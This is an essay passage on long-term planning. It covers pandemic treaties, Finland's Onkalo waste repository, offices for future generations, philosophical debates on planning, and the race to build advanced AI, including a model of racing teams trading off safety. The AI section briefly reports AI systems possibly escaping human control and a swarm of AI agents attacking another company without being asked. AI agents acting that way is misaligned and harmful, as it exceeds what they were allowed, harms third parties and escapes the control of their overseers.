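Governments had also decided to prepare for a pandemic, but their plans had faults from the start and they often failed to follow through. International rules that came into force in 2007 required every country to be able to detect and contain outbreaks by 2012, but only about a fifth said they had met the deadline. The United States handed out tens of millions of protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them. Britain's public inquiry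 into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza, and that it had failed to act on lessons from its own exercises.

South Korea prepared better for Covid after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. The government changed the law so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly, and laboratories were testing on a large scale within weeks of the first Covid cases. In 2019 an international index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had far more Covid deaths per head than South Korea, which suggests that the index measured plans better than it predicted whether governments would carry them out.

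After Covid, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent more than three years negotiating a Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. They left out the most disputed part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports that several countries, especially in Africa, want guaranteed access to the resulting products if they share their data, while European countries with large drug industries worry that compulsory sharing would discourage research.

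Countries can't sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). They missed their deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing what should count as a pathogen "with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the November round they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemics, said in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away.

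The dispute is partly about who gets vaccines first when there aren't enough, and more patience wouldn't settle that. But delay could do harm if interest in pandemics fades as interest in levees did in New Orleans. Some less ambitious reforms are already in place. For example, amendments to the older health rules took effect in September 2025.

### A hole in the Finnish rock

Finland's plan for nuclear waste has the longest horizon of the four, because spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. At Onkalo, on the country's west coast, the company Posiva has dug tunnels more than 400 metres down in rock nearly two billion years old. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and surround them with clay, then fill in the tunnels about a century from now.

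In 1983 the Finnish government told the nuclear companies to choose a site by 2000 and be ready to start burying fuel around 2020. The local council, which had a veto, voted in favour in January 2000, and parliament approved the project the next year by 159 votes to 3. Digging began in 2004. The plan has continued under about a dozen prime ministers with only a modest delay. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, but the regulator's review ran well past its original deadline, and no spent fuel had been buried by the end of 2025.

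Several things made it easier for Finland to keep to its plan for nuclear waste. A 1994 law banned exports of the waste, so Finland could no longer send any to Russia. The companies that produce the waste pay for its disposal through a dedicated state fund, much like the funds that Jacobs and Matthews found voters more willing to support. Because the waste is in Finland, the Finns benefit from what they pay for whatever other countries do. Later generations should also have very little to do, because the sealed tunnels should need no guards or repairs. Finland has had to follow through for about forty years and will have to for another hundred, far less than the lifetime of the waste.

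The United States had the same forecast and made a similar decision at almost the same time. A 1982 law required the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power companies by January 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada despite the state's objections, and the Obama administration later abandoned the project. The government has paid the power companies over $10 billion in damages for failing to take the fuel. The United States also has a dedicated fund, which now holds more than $40 billion, but Congress has to approve any spending from it. So a fund doesn't guarantee that a plan will be carried out if the people nearby never agreed to it.

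### The disasters that didn't happen

Four cases can show that long-range plans sometimes work, but not how often. Writers on this subject keep choosing the same examples, and ozone and Onkalo are famous because they went unusually well. If the nuclear waste example were the United States instead of Finland, it would be a failure rather than a success.

"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects" (2022), a broader review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is less encouraging. It gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and found that treaties on trade and finance had generally worked, but most others hadn't. The only design feature that seemed to help was a means of enforcement. The findings still depend on which treaties researchers had chosen to study, but researchers didn't choose them to make a point about planning.

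The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because prevented disasters leave little to see. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computers that might mistake the new year for 1900. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Voters have the same difficulty judging a levee when their street has stayed dry. Ozone is an exception, because scientists can simulate the world without the treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that without any controls, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Nobody has made such a calculation for most successful plans, so the visible record probably makes governments look somewhat worse at planning than they are.

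### A spokesman for people not yet born

Some countries have tried to improve their planning by giving future people a representative. The oldest such body still operating is the Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament, which began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members respond to a report on the long term that each government must produce, and study subjects such as new technology. "Encouraging a longer time horizon" (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) credits the committee with getting government and parliament to discuss the long term regularly. But it rarely handles bills, and its direct influence on legislation is small. It probably helps most with foresight. It played no part in setting Onkalo's timetable, which is ten years older than the committee.

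Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their conduct. Public bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can refuse to follow them. The best-known success is the 2019 cancellation of a motorway extension near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. Her opposition may have helped, although the Welsh first minister also cited the cost, and environmental groups had campaigned against the road for years.

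The Auditor General for Wales, who has to check whether public bodies obey the law, is a better guide to the law's effects than the commissioner's own reports. In his 2025 report "No time to lose", he found that it had made a difference in places but wasn't producing the intended system-wide change. He wanted much more spending on prevention. The law is also hard to enforce. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure in 2019, a judge held that its duties were too general and aspirational for the court to intervene. Britain's Climate Change Act is easier to enforce because it sets legally binding numerical limits on emissions for five-year periods. Campaigners persuaded judges in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting those limits were unlawful.

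Two other countries gave their representatives stronger powers but later removed those powers. Israel's parliament appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. He could demand information and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him delay it. Members of parliament complained about interference and cost, left the post empty when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished it. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints about the environment and take cases to court. From 2012, a new constitutional system made the commissioner a deputy of the general ombudsman, with fewer powers.

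The Finnish committee, which can't block anything, has lasted more than thirty years, while the Israeli and Hungarian offices kept their powers for five years or less. These are too few cases to show that such offices survive only if they can't obstruct the government. Hungary's government was also weakening many kinds of independent institutions at the time, so the commissioner's loss of powers may have had little to do with future generations. But these offices are unusually vulnerable because the people they represent can't vote against a government that abolishes them, as pensioners can when a government abolishes their pension. An office that obstructs the government therefore needs support from people alive today.

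In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. They promised to take the long term into account in their decisions and to make better use of science and forecasting, but the declaration isn't legally binding and contains no penalties. It notes a proposal for a special envoy for future generations, a post the secretary-general had apparently not filled by the end of 2025. Member states have agreed to meet in 2028 to review what they have done to carry out the declaration.

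## Should a civilisation plan the way a person does?

Offices for future generations are based on the idea that people today should give things up for people who will live later. A common argument for this compares humanity to a person. A prudent woman saves for her old age, so humanity should look after its own future, and if it doesn't, it is reckless, like Ord's adolescent. The comparison is much older than this argument, and people have used it to support very different advice.

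### A body with or without a brain

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates wants to find out what makes a person just. He suggests looking at a city first, because justice will be easier to see there, just as words are easier to read in larger letters. The city's rulers, soldiers and producers correspond to the soul's reason, spirit and appetite. City and soul both do well when each part does its own work and the wise part rules. Plato concludes that philosophers should govern.

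Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the English executed their king. He described the state as an artificial man, with the sovereign as its soul, officials as its joints, and civil war as its death. He wanted his readers to obey the sovereign because he thought a crowd becomes one person only when somebody has the authority to act for all of it.

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison in more detail. In "The Social Organism" (1860), he noted that societies, like animals, grow, develop specialised parts that depend on one another, and outlive the units they consist of. He compared railways to blood vessels and telegraph wires to nerves. Yet Spencer opposed state schools, poor relief and most regulation of business. He pointed out that an animal's feeling is concentrated in one place, whereas in a society every member feels. He concluded that a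 society exists for its members and has no welfare apart from theirs.

The biologist Thomas Huxley objected in 1871 that if comparing a society to a body supports any kind of government, it supports a very powerful one, because a muscle in a healthy body doesn't decide for itself when to contract. Herbert Spencer, who had used the comparison to defend limited government, answered that the brain directs the limbs but mostly leaves the stomach alone. He thought a government should likewise handle defence and let industry run itself.

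Both men knew anatomy well, but they still disagreed because each chose the organs that supported his view. The comparison can suggest that a society needs a planner, but we need evidence about societies to know whether it does.

### Somebody else's old age

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls criticised utilitarians, who want society to produce the largest total of well-being, for applying one person's reasoning to a whole society. If a woman of thirty gives up 100 units of benefit and gets 150 at seventy, she bears the loss herself and ends up 50 better off. If the people of 2030 give up 100 and the people of 2130 get 150, the total also rises by 50, but the people of 2030 are 100 worse off and are never compensated. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

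People in 2130 may not need our help either. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer than we are, so a general duty to save would transfer wealth from poorer people to richer ones. Rawls quoted the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who complained that later generations profit from the labour of earlier ones without giving up as much themselves.

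Rawls still thought that each generation should save something. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing which generation they belonged to. They would reject saving nothing, because they might live late, and saving as much as possible, because they might live early. He expected them to agree to save until their society had secure, just institutions, and after that only to maintain them. This is a duty of fairness, and it limits what anyone has to give up.

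The separateness of persons also makes neglect look worse. A smoker mostly harms himself, and many people think that is his own business, but a generation that drains an aquifer leaves later people short of water, though they got no benefit from using it up. We can therefore criticise a reckless generation more severely than a reckless person, and we don't have to treat the generation as a single person to do so.

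The gap between the two cases may be narrower than Rawls thought. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy treats his older self almost as another person. If Parfit was right that the links between our younger and older selves are weaker than we assume, the boy's choice is a little like harming somebody else. This brings prudence closer to morality, but it doesn't support the idea that people in 2030 can be compensated in 2130 for what they give up.

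### The price of tin

Even if we owe future people a great deal, a central plan may be a poor way to provide it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that most of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and canneries use less of it or look for substitutes, even if they don't know why the price rose. To get the same result, a planner would have to know what the people in each business know about their machines and customers. Much of that knowledge would be out of date by the time it reached the planner, and people couldn't put some of it into words.

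Hayek said the dispute over planning was about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves. He didn't oppose planning as such. The members of a society can therefore make many plans without anyone planning for the society as a whole.

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, the economist Vernon Smith distinguished constructivist rationality, in which people reason out what to do, from ecological rationality, which is found in practices that work well although nobody designed them. In the market experiments he began in the 1950s, students acting as buyers knew only what a unit was worth to them, and those acting as sellers knew only what it would cost them to supply. Within a few rounds of bidding, prices usually settled close to the level an economist would have calculated from everyone's figures.

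Technology can improve in a similar way. According to *Paradox of diversity*, societies are "collective brains", in which solutions build up because people copy what works, even if they don't understand why. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each participant saw some of the previous one's attempts. Later participants produced faster wheels than earlier ones but didn't understand the physics any better.

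Hayek was right that the lack of a planner doesn't prove that a society is failing, but it doesn't prove success either. Practices that people follow without understanding are also hard to rebuild once lost. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many older members of an Inuit group in northern Greenland. The survivors lost important skills, couldn't reconstruct them, and declined for decades.

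Prices protect future interests better than one might expect, because a seventy-year-old can plant oaks and sell the young woodland to someone willing to wait for the timber. But nobody owns the ozone layer, and the people of 2130 can't bid for anything today. Even Hayek accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that prices are not enough where deforestation or factory smoke harms people other than the owner.

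### A custom that nobody can explain

The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, used this outlook to criticise List and Pettit. He considers their account constructivist because they treat inconsistent group judgments as a primary threat to a group's rationality and generally prefer to resolve them by voting on premises. He contrasts it with an ecological approach inspired by Hayek, Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that a rule of thumb is rational to the degree that it suits its environment.

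Suppose the chemical company has a custom of halting any production line that leaks twice in a month. The board never voted on the reasons, and its three members would give three incompatible ones. The custom is a poor basis for a decision by List and Pettit's standard, but a good one by the ecological standard if lines that leak twice usually go on to fail.

This seems right for dangers the company has met often. But the custom would be useless for a new chemical that explodes without leaking first. Somebody would have to foresee the explosion by reasoning from premises about the chemical, and the board would have to act on the conclusion. The ecological view is therefore weakest for unprecedented dangers, which most worry writers like Ord.

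Gaus later extended his doubts to political ideals. D'Agostino (2018), in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, explains that Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* rejects using a picture of the ideal society to guide reform, because the factors that make a society good interact in such complex ways. The reformer is like a climber in fog who can tell whether the next few steps go up, but not where the highest peak is. It may lie across a valley, so a reformer who heads for it may make society worse for years and then find that she guessed wrong. This is a strong argument against planning for a perfect society, but a much weaker one against planning to avoid disaster, which doesn't require knowing what a perfect society would look like.

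### A forest in straight lines

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes what can happen when planners simplify the thing they govern. It begins with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony started to replace mixed woodland with conifers such as Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. They could then calculate how much timber a plot would yield decades later. The first crop did very well because the old woodland had built up the soil. The next grew much worse, after the foresters had cleared away the dead wood and undergrowth that fed the soil and sheltered birds and insects.

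The damage took about a century to show clearly. The foresters had looked further ahead than most governments do and kept to their decision for generations. Their plan failed because they thought of a forest as little more than timber.

In the mid-1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force. Officials preferred sites near main roads, where they could reach the inhabitants and provide services. The farmers knew which of their old plots did well in a dry year, but that knowledge was of little use in the new places.

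Scott chose cases that went badly, so they can't show how often large plans fail. He thought planning led to the worst disasters only when combined with great confidence in science, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. Finland's nuclear waste plan also relied on great confidence in science, but a local council could veto the site. Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer steps they could undo, and expect surprises.

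### A log in the rapids

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that humanity can carry out large plans at all. In 2014 FQXi, which funds research on basic questions in physics, held an essay contest on how humanity should steer the future. Hanson introduced his entry in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, and it won a special commendation and $1,000.

He asks the reader to imagine holding on to a log in a wide, fast river at night, with rough water ahead. The sensible thing is to study the water ahead, work out which spots you could reach, and start swimming before it is too late, rather than think about which river you would prefer. He argues that humanity should likewise try to see what will happen if it does nothing, because it will probably do very little. People coordinate badly, especially over larger areas and longer times, and he adds that organisations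 rarely plan more than a decade ahead.

This is a useful corrective to plans that assume a world government. But Hanson also thinks that seeing a danger is the hard part and that deciding how to avoid it is easy. The record of climate policy suggests otherwise, since scientists described the danger of warming fairly accurately in 1979. Two hundred governments that share a climate have to agree on a response, whereas one person can act as soon as she sees the danger.

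### When nothing weeds out bad customs

Hanson has since come to think the river is more dangerous than he had supposed, and he explained why to an interviewer, Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He thinks human success depends mainly on cultural evolution, in which people inherit habits and values from one another, and groups with harmful ones shrink or disappear. His blog post *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists four conditions that affect how well this works, and he thinks all four have got worse.

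| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few large cultures, and one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | A bad custom could ruin a village | Wealth and peace let bad customs last |
| Change in surroundings | World economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | People tried to do as their parents did | Activists, often young, try to change the culture |

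He compares this to driving faster down a road with more bends while the steering gets looser. The culture can then drift into customs that don't sustain it, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects something like the fall of Rome, with the population shrinking first, then the economy, then innovation. Eventually, he expects, groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), will replace today's main culture. He says there are 400,000 Amish and that they double every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 400 million in two centuries, and in just under three centuries they would outnumber the world's present population.

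That calculation assumes the Amish keep having large families for three centuries while everything around them changes. Hanson grants that many Amish have left to live more like their neighbours, and that the Mormon church moved towards the mainstream.

Hanson's general argument is also less secure than the table suggests. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, starts from his claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. When Ivan asked how much more, Hanson said the difference was substantial but he would have to go back to the papers. He also often cites companies as evidence. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he writes that firms last less than 20 years in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and mostly fall because their cultures go bad. A reader replied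 that firms may get into the index partly by luck, which then runs out.

A custom can also be bad for a culture's survival but good for the people in it. If women have fewer children because they have more choices, the lower birth rate alone isn't evidence that they are worse off. Hanson replies that people who value open inquiry, democracy or equality between the sexes should want a culture with these things to survive.

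### Can both of Hanson's views be right?

Hanson argues in his early essay that humanity can hardly steer its future, and warns in his later work that things will go badly if it doesn't. The two claims are compatible, because humanity can be in danger even if it has little power to avoid it. In 2014 Hanson took comfort from the thought that the world is much as it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. His later theory of drift explains why they didn't need to, since harsh selection removed the cultures that went wrong. If that selection has weakened, we can no longer expect doing nothing to be safe just because it was safe in the past.

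His advice is harder to reconcile. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". This would mean learning how to manage a culture, inventing more competent governments, and changing what people value, which looks a lot like redesigning the culture itself.

He prefers a type of government called *futarchy*, in which voters choose a measure of success and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. He would give roughly 30 per cent of the weight to a goal that people might treat as sacred and that a collapsing civilisation couldn't reach, such as having a million people live in space. He hopes people would make sacrifices for such a goal that they wouldn't make to prevent cultural drift.

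Futarchy is partly an answer to Hayek, because its markets would gather scattered knowledge for a shared purpose. But Hanson admits that even the best experts have little idea how policy could change a culture to prevent collapse, so the markets might have little to gather. He wants to practise on companies first, which is closer to his advice to look before you swim. He was still writing about "directed culture trials" in October (Hanson, 2026).

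Ivan remarked that a fall followed by a new civilisation didn't sound too bad compared with extinction. Hanson thinks the risk of extinction is smaller than people in Ivan's circle believe. If he is wrong, cultural drift may not be the most urgent thing to plan against, because a civilisation can rise again after a fall only if somebody survives.

### No second attempt

Hayek's markets, the ecological approach and Scott's small steps all depend on people learning from their mistakes. In a 2002 article, Bostrom argued that this method can't work for dangers that could end humanity's future, because nobody would be left to learn.

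Hanson's villages show how much depends on having many separate attempts. Suppose that each of a thousand villages has a 1 per cent chance every year of adopting a ruinous custom. About ten collapse in the first year, and the rest can see what those ten did. Now suppose that the whole world shares its customs and has the same 1 per cent chance. Most decades pass without any trouble, which looks like evidence of safety, but the chance of ruin within a century is

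1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley and is equally likely to bring a gain of 30 or a loss of 20. Building it now is worth 5 on average. If ten years of study would reveal which outcome to expect, the government could build only in the good case, which is worth 15 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 10.

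Hanson used a similar argument about AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks, because people would know more later and could use the resources for something else now. Waiting is sensible if the knowledge arrives before the danger, but if the danger may come first, people could lose the chance to act. So a government has to compare what it would lose by preparing too early with what it would lose by preparing too late. For example, a flood could destroy a town that didn't build a levee, which would be a greater loss than the money spent on a levee that wasn't needed.

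### Asteroids, smallpox and the fear of too many people

Planning against a few irreversible outcomes is a much smaller task than planning a whole society. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 per cent of the large asteroids that come near the earth's orbit, and it reached that goal a few years late. In a 2022 test, it changed a small asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Neither project required anyone to decide what a good society looks like or to move people into new villages.

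A narrow plan can also leave room for local knowledge. The campaign against smallpox had one goal, to eradicate the disease, and began by trying to vaccinate nearly everybody. In eastern Nigeria in 1966, the doctor William Foege didn't have enough vaccine for that, so his team traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This worked so well that the campaign adopted it in other countries. A central authority set the goal without needing to know the best method beforehand.

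*Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history*, a post on the EA Forum, draws the same distinction. It suggests that preparing for pandemics is less likely to backfire than persuading humanity to hold a "long reflection", a proposed period in which people would work out what they ultimately value before making irreversible choices. The writer admits to being biased on the subject.

Some dangers need a broader plan than the ozone treaty, which restricted a short list of chemicals for which companies found substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from heating, transport, farming and most of industry, so a detailed plan to prevent climate change could direct much of the economy. A carbon tax avoids some of this because the government sets the charge for emissions, and people who know their own factories and houses decide how to cut them. Cultural drift would be harder still to address with a narrow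 plan, because the remedy involves how people marry, raise children and choose their values.

A government can also act against a catastrophe that never comes. In the late 1960s some prominent writers predicted that population growth would soon cause hundreds of millions of deaths from famine. India's government, which had long worried about population growth, sterilised millions of people during the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. The predicted famines didn't come, largely because farmers grew much more food. A government can lift a carbon tax if the forecasts turn out to be wrong, but India's government couldn't give the people it sterilised the children they would have had. So Scott's preference for reversible steps matters even when the danger is irreversible.

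## Can governments and companies act together on the risks of advanced AI?

A government that prepares for advanced AI can act too early or too late, and the experts who advise it disagree by decades about when the technology will arrive. The companies building it also worry about the risks, but each could lose business to the others if it slowed down alone. This makes AI a harder case than the ozone layer, where the United States would have gained from acting even if nobody else had.

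### Experts who disagree by twenty years

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing the field has to the climate panel's assessments. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with backing from over 30 countries and international organisations. They warn that people may use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, that systems may escape human control, and that society may suffer wider damage, such as lost jobs. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules, while those that wait may act too late to prevent harm. Like the climate panel, the experts leave the decisions to governments.

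So governments know roughly what could go wrong, but they know much less about when. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. It asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in May that there was roughly a 60 per cent chance of an AI system building its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

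These forecasts are about different events, since AI could take over AI research long before it matched the best lawyers and accountants. But people also disagree about how fast the technology is moving. In April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a system that can do a day's work now could do a month's work in about a year and a half. The research organisation METR estimated that the doubling time averaged about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate it would take two and a half years, though either trend could stop.

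Disagreement about timing matters less when preparations require little sacrifice. Suppose one official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the world will need to slow AI down within five years, and another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Being unable to slow it down when necessary would cause a loss of 50 units. If developing the tools to do so takes 1 unit, both officials should develop them, because the expected loss without them is 30 units for the first and 5 for the second. If the only way to avoid the loss is to halt AI development today, which would sacrifice 20 units, only the first official should halt it.

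In July, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The 1,171 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement asks only for the option to slow down and doesn't say when to use it, so somebody who expects powerful AI in 2050 could sign it.

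Timing also affects which tools are worth having. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act's main duties for high-risk uses will start in December 2027. A law proposed today that took as long would start to apply in the summer of 2033. That would be early enough if the median expert is right, but about five years too late if Clark is right.

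### A race that rewards carelessness

One reason nobody had slowed down, the employees said, is that each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of the effects of such pressure, "Racing to the Precipice".

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

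Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but its AI is more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these two effects balance when

s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than that. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because if skill varies a lot, cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

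If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)). If everybody's capability is public, the leader chooses s = (its lead over the second team) / e, because with any more safety the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Both formulas again stop at 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the average chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
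|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

As in the five-state game, the teams would all do better if they could agree to be careful. If five uninformed teams all chose full safety, each would have a one-in-five chance of a payoff of 1, for an expected payoff of 0.2. When they race, each team's expected payoff falls to 0.08.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but not always. With μ = 1, enmity of only 0.1 and each team knowing its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39 to 38 per cent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than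 the best of two and can therefore be more careful.

Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for the five uninformed teams in the table from 60 to 20 per cent. An enmity of 1 is extreme, since it means a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. But some politicians come close to it when they talk about China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "Nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

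In the real race, companies release new AI systems several times a year, so they can respond to one another's behaviour, whereas the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once. Customers may also pay for safety, which is purely a handicap in the model. The result isn't an argument against inspections, because the information that does harm in the model is about the teams' capabilities. If teams could check one another's precautions and respond, they might be able to cooperate.

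The New Indian Express also describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning the race. Depending on the figures used, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but reducing its supply of computer chips doesn't have the same effect.

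The two models seem to have opposite implications for America's restrictions on selling chips to China. In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions, so the restrictions could make AI safer. In the Leuven model, they don't change the laggard's reason to race. The restrictions could also increase enmity, which would cancel some of the benefit in Armstrong's model.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

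In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anybody asking them to. Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

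He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs help from governments, because companies that agree to limit their progress may break competition law. The third is harder still, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip restrictions in the meantime.

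The heads of the other leading companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to admit evaluators. The companies could therefore agree to slow down without first agreeing on when powerful AI would arrive. But of these statements, only the promise about evaluators required anyone to do anything.

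*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on 30 November, calls for legislation on compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader rules for pacing the most advanced models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one, which would allow four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, which would allow about 26 rounds. Neither limit slows a company whose models already take longer than the waiting period to build, so both mainly guard against a sudden acceleration.

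The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Both companies accept some limit, but Amodei mainly wants to control how quickly AI improves, while Altman and Brockman mainly want to control how far it gets ahead of people.

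### "When has an industry ever asked for this?"

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within three days of the September essay. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, makes this charge against Anthropic directly. Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The most advanced models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so a much higher threshold would still cover them. He says that under the lower threshold, a start-up that adapted somebody else's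 free model might have to follow all the same rules as Anthropic.

Sacks may be right about the threshold, but Congress could raise it to meet his objection. His argument doesn't show that the largest models are safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is just as suspicious of Amodei's commercial interests but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the worst arrangement is a few companies racing for market share and investors' money, and that the industry shouldn't police itself.

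Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had another reason for doubting that the whole industry needed to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. This suggests he expects companies to hold back dangerous models without an agreement. Companies sometimes do this, but in Armstrong's model a company with a close rival holds back less than it would like.

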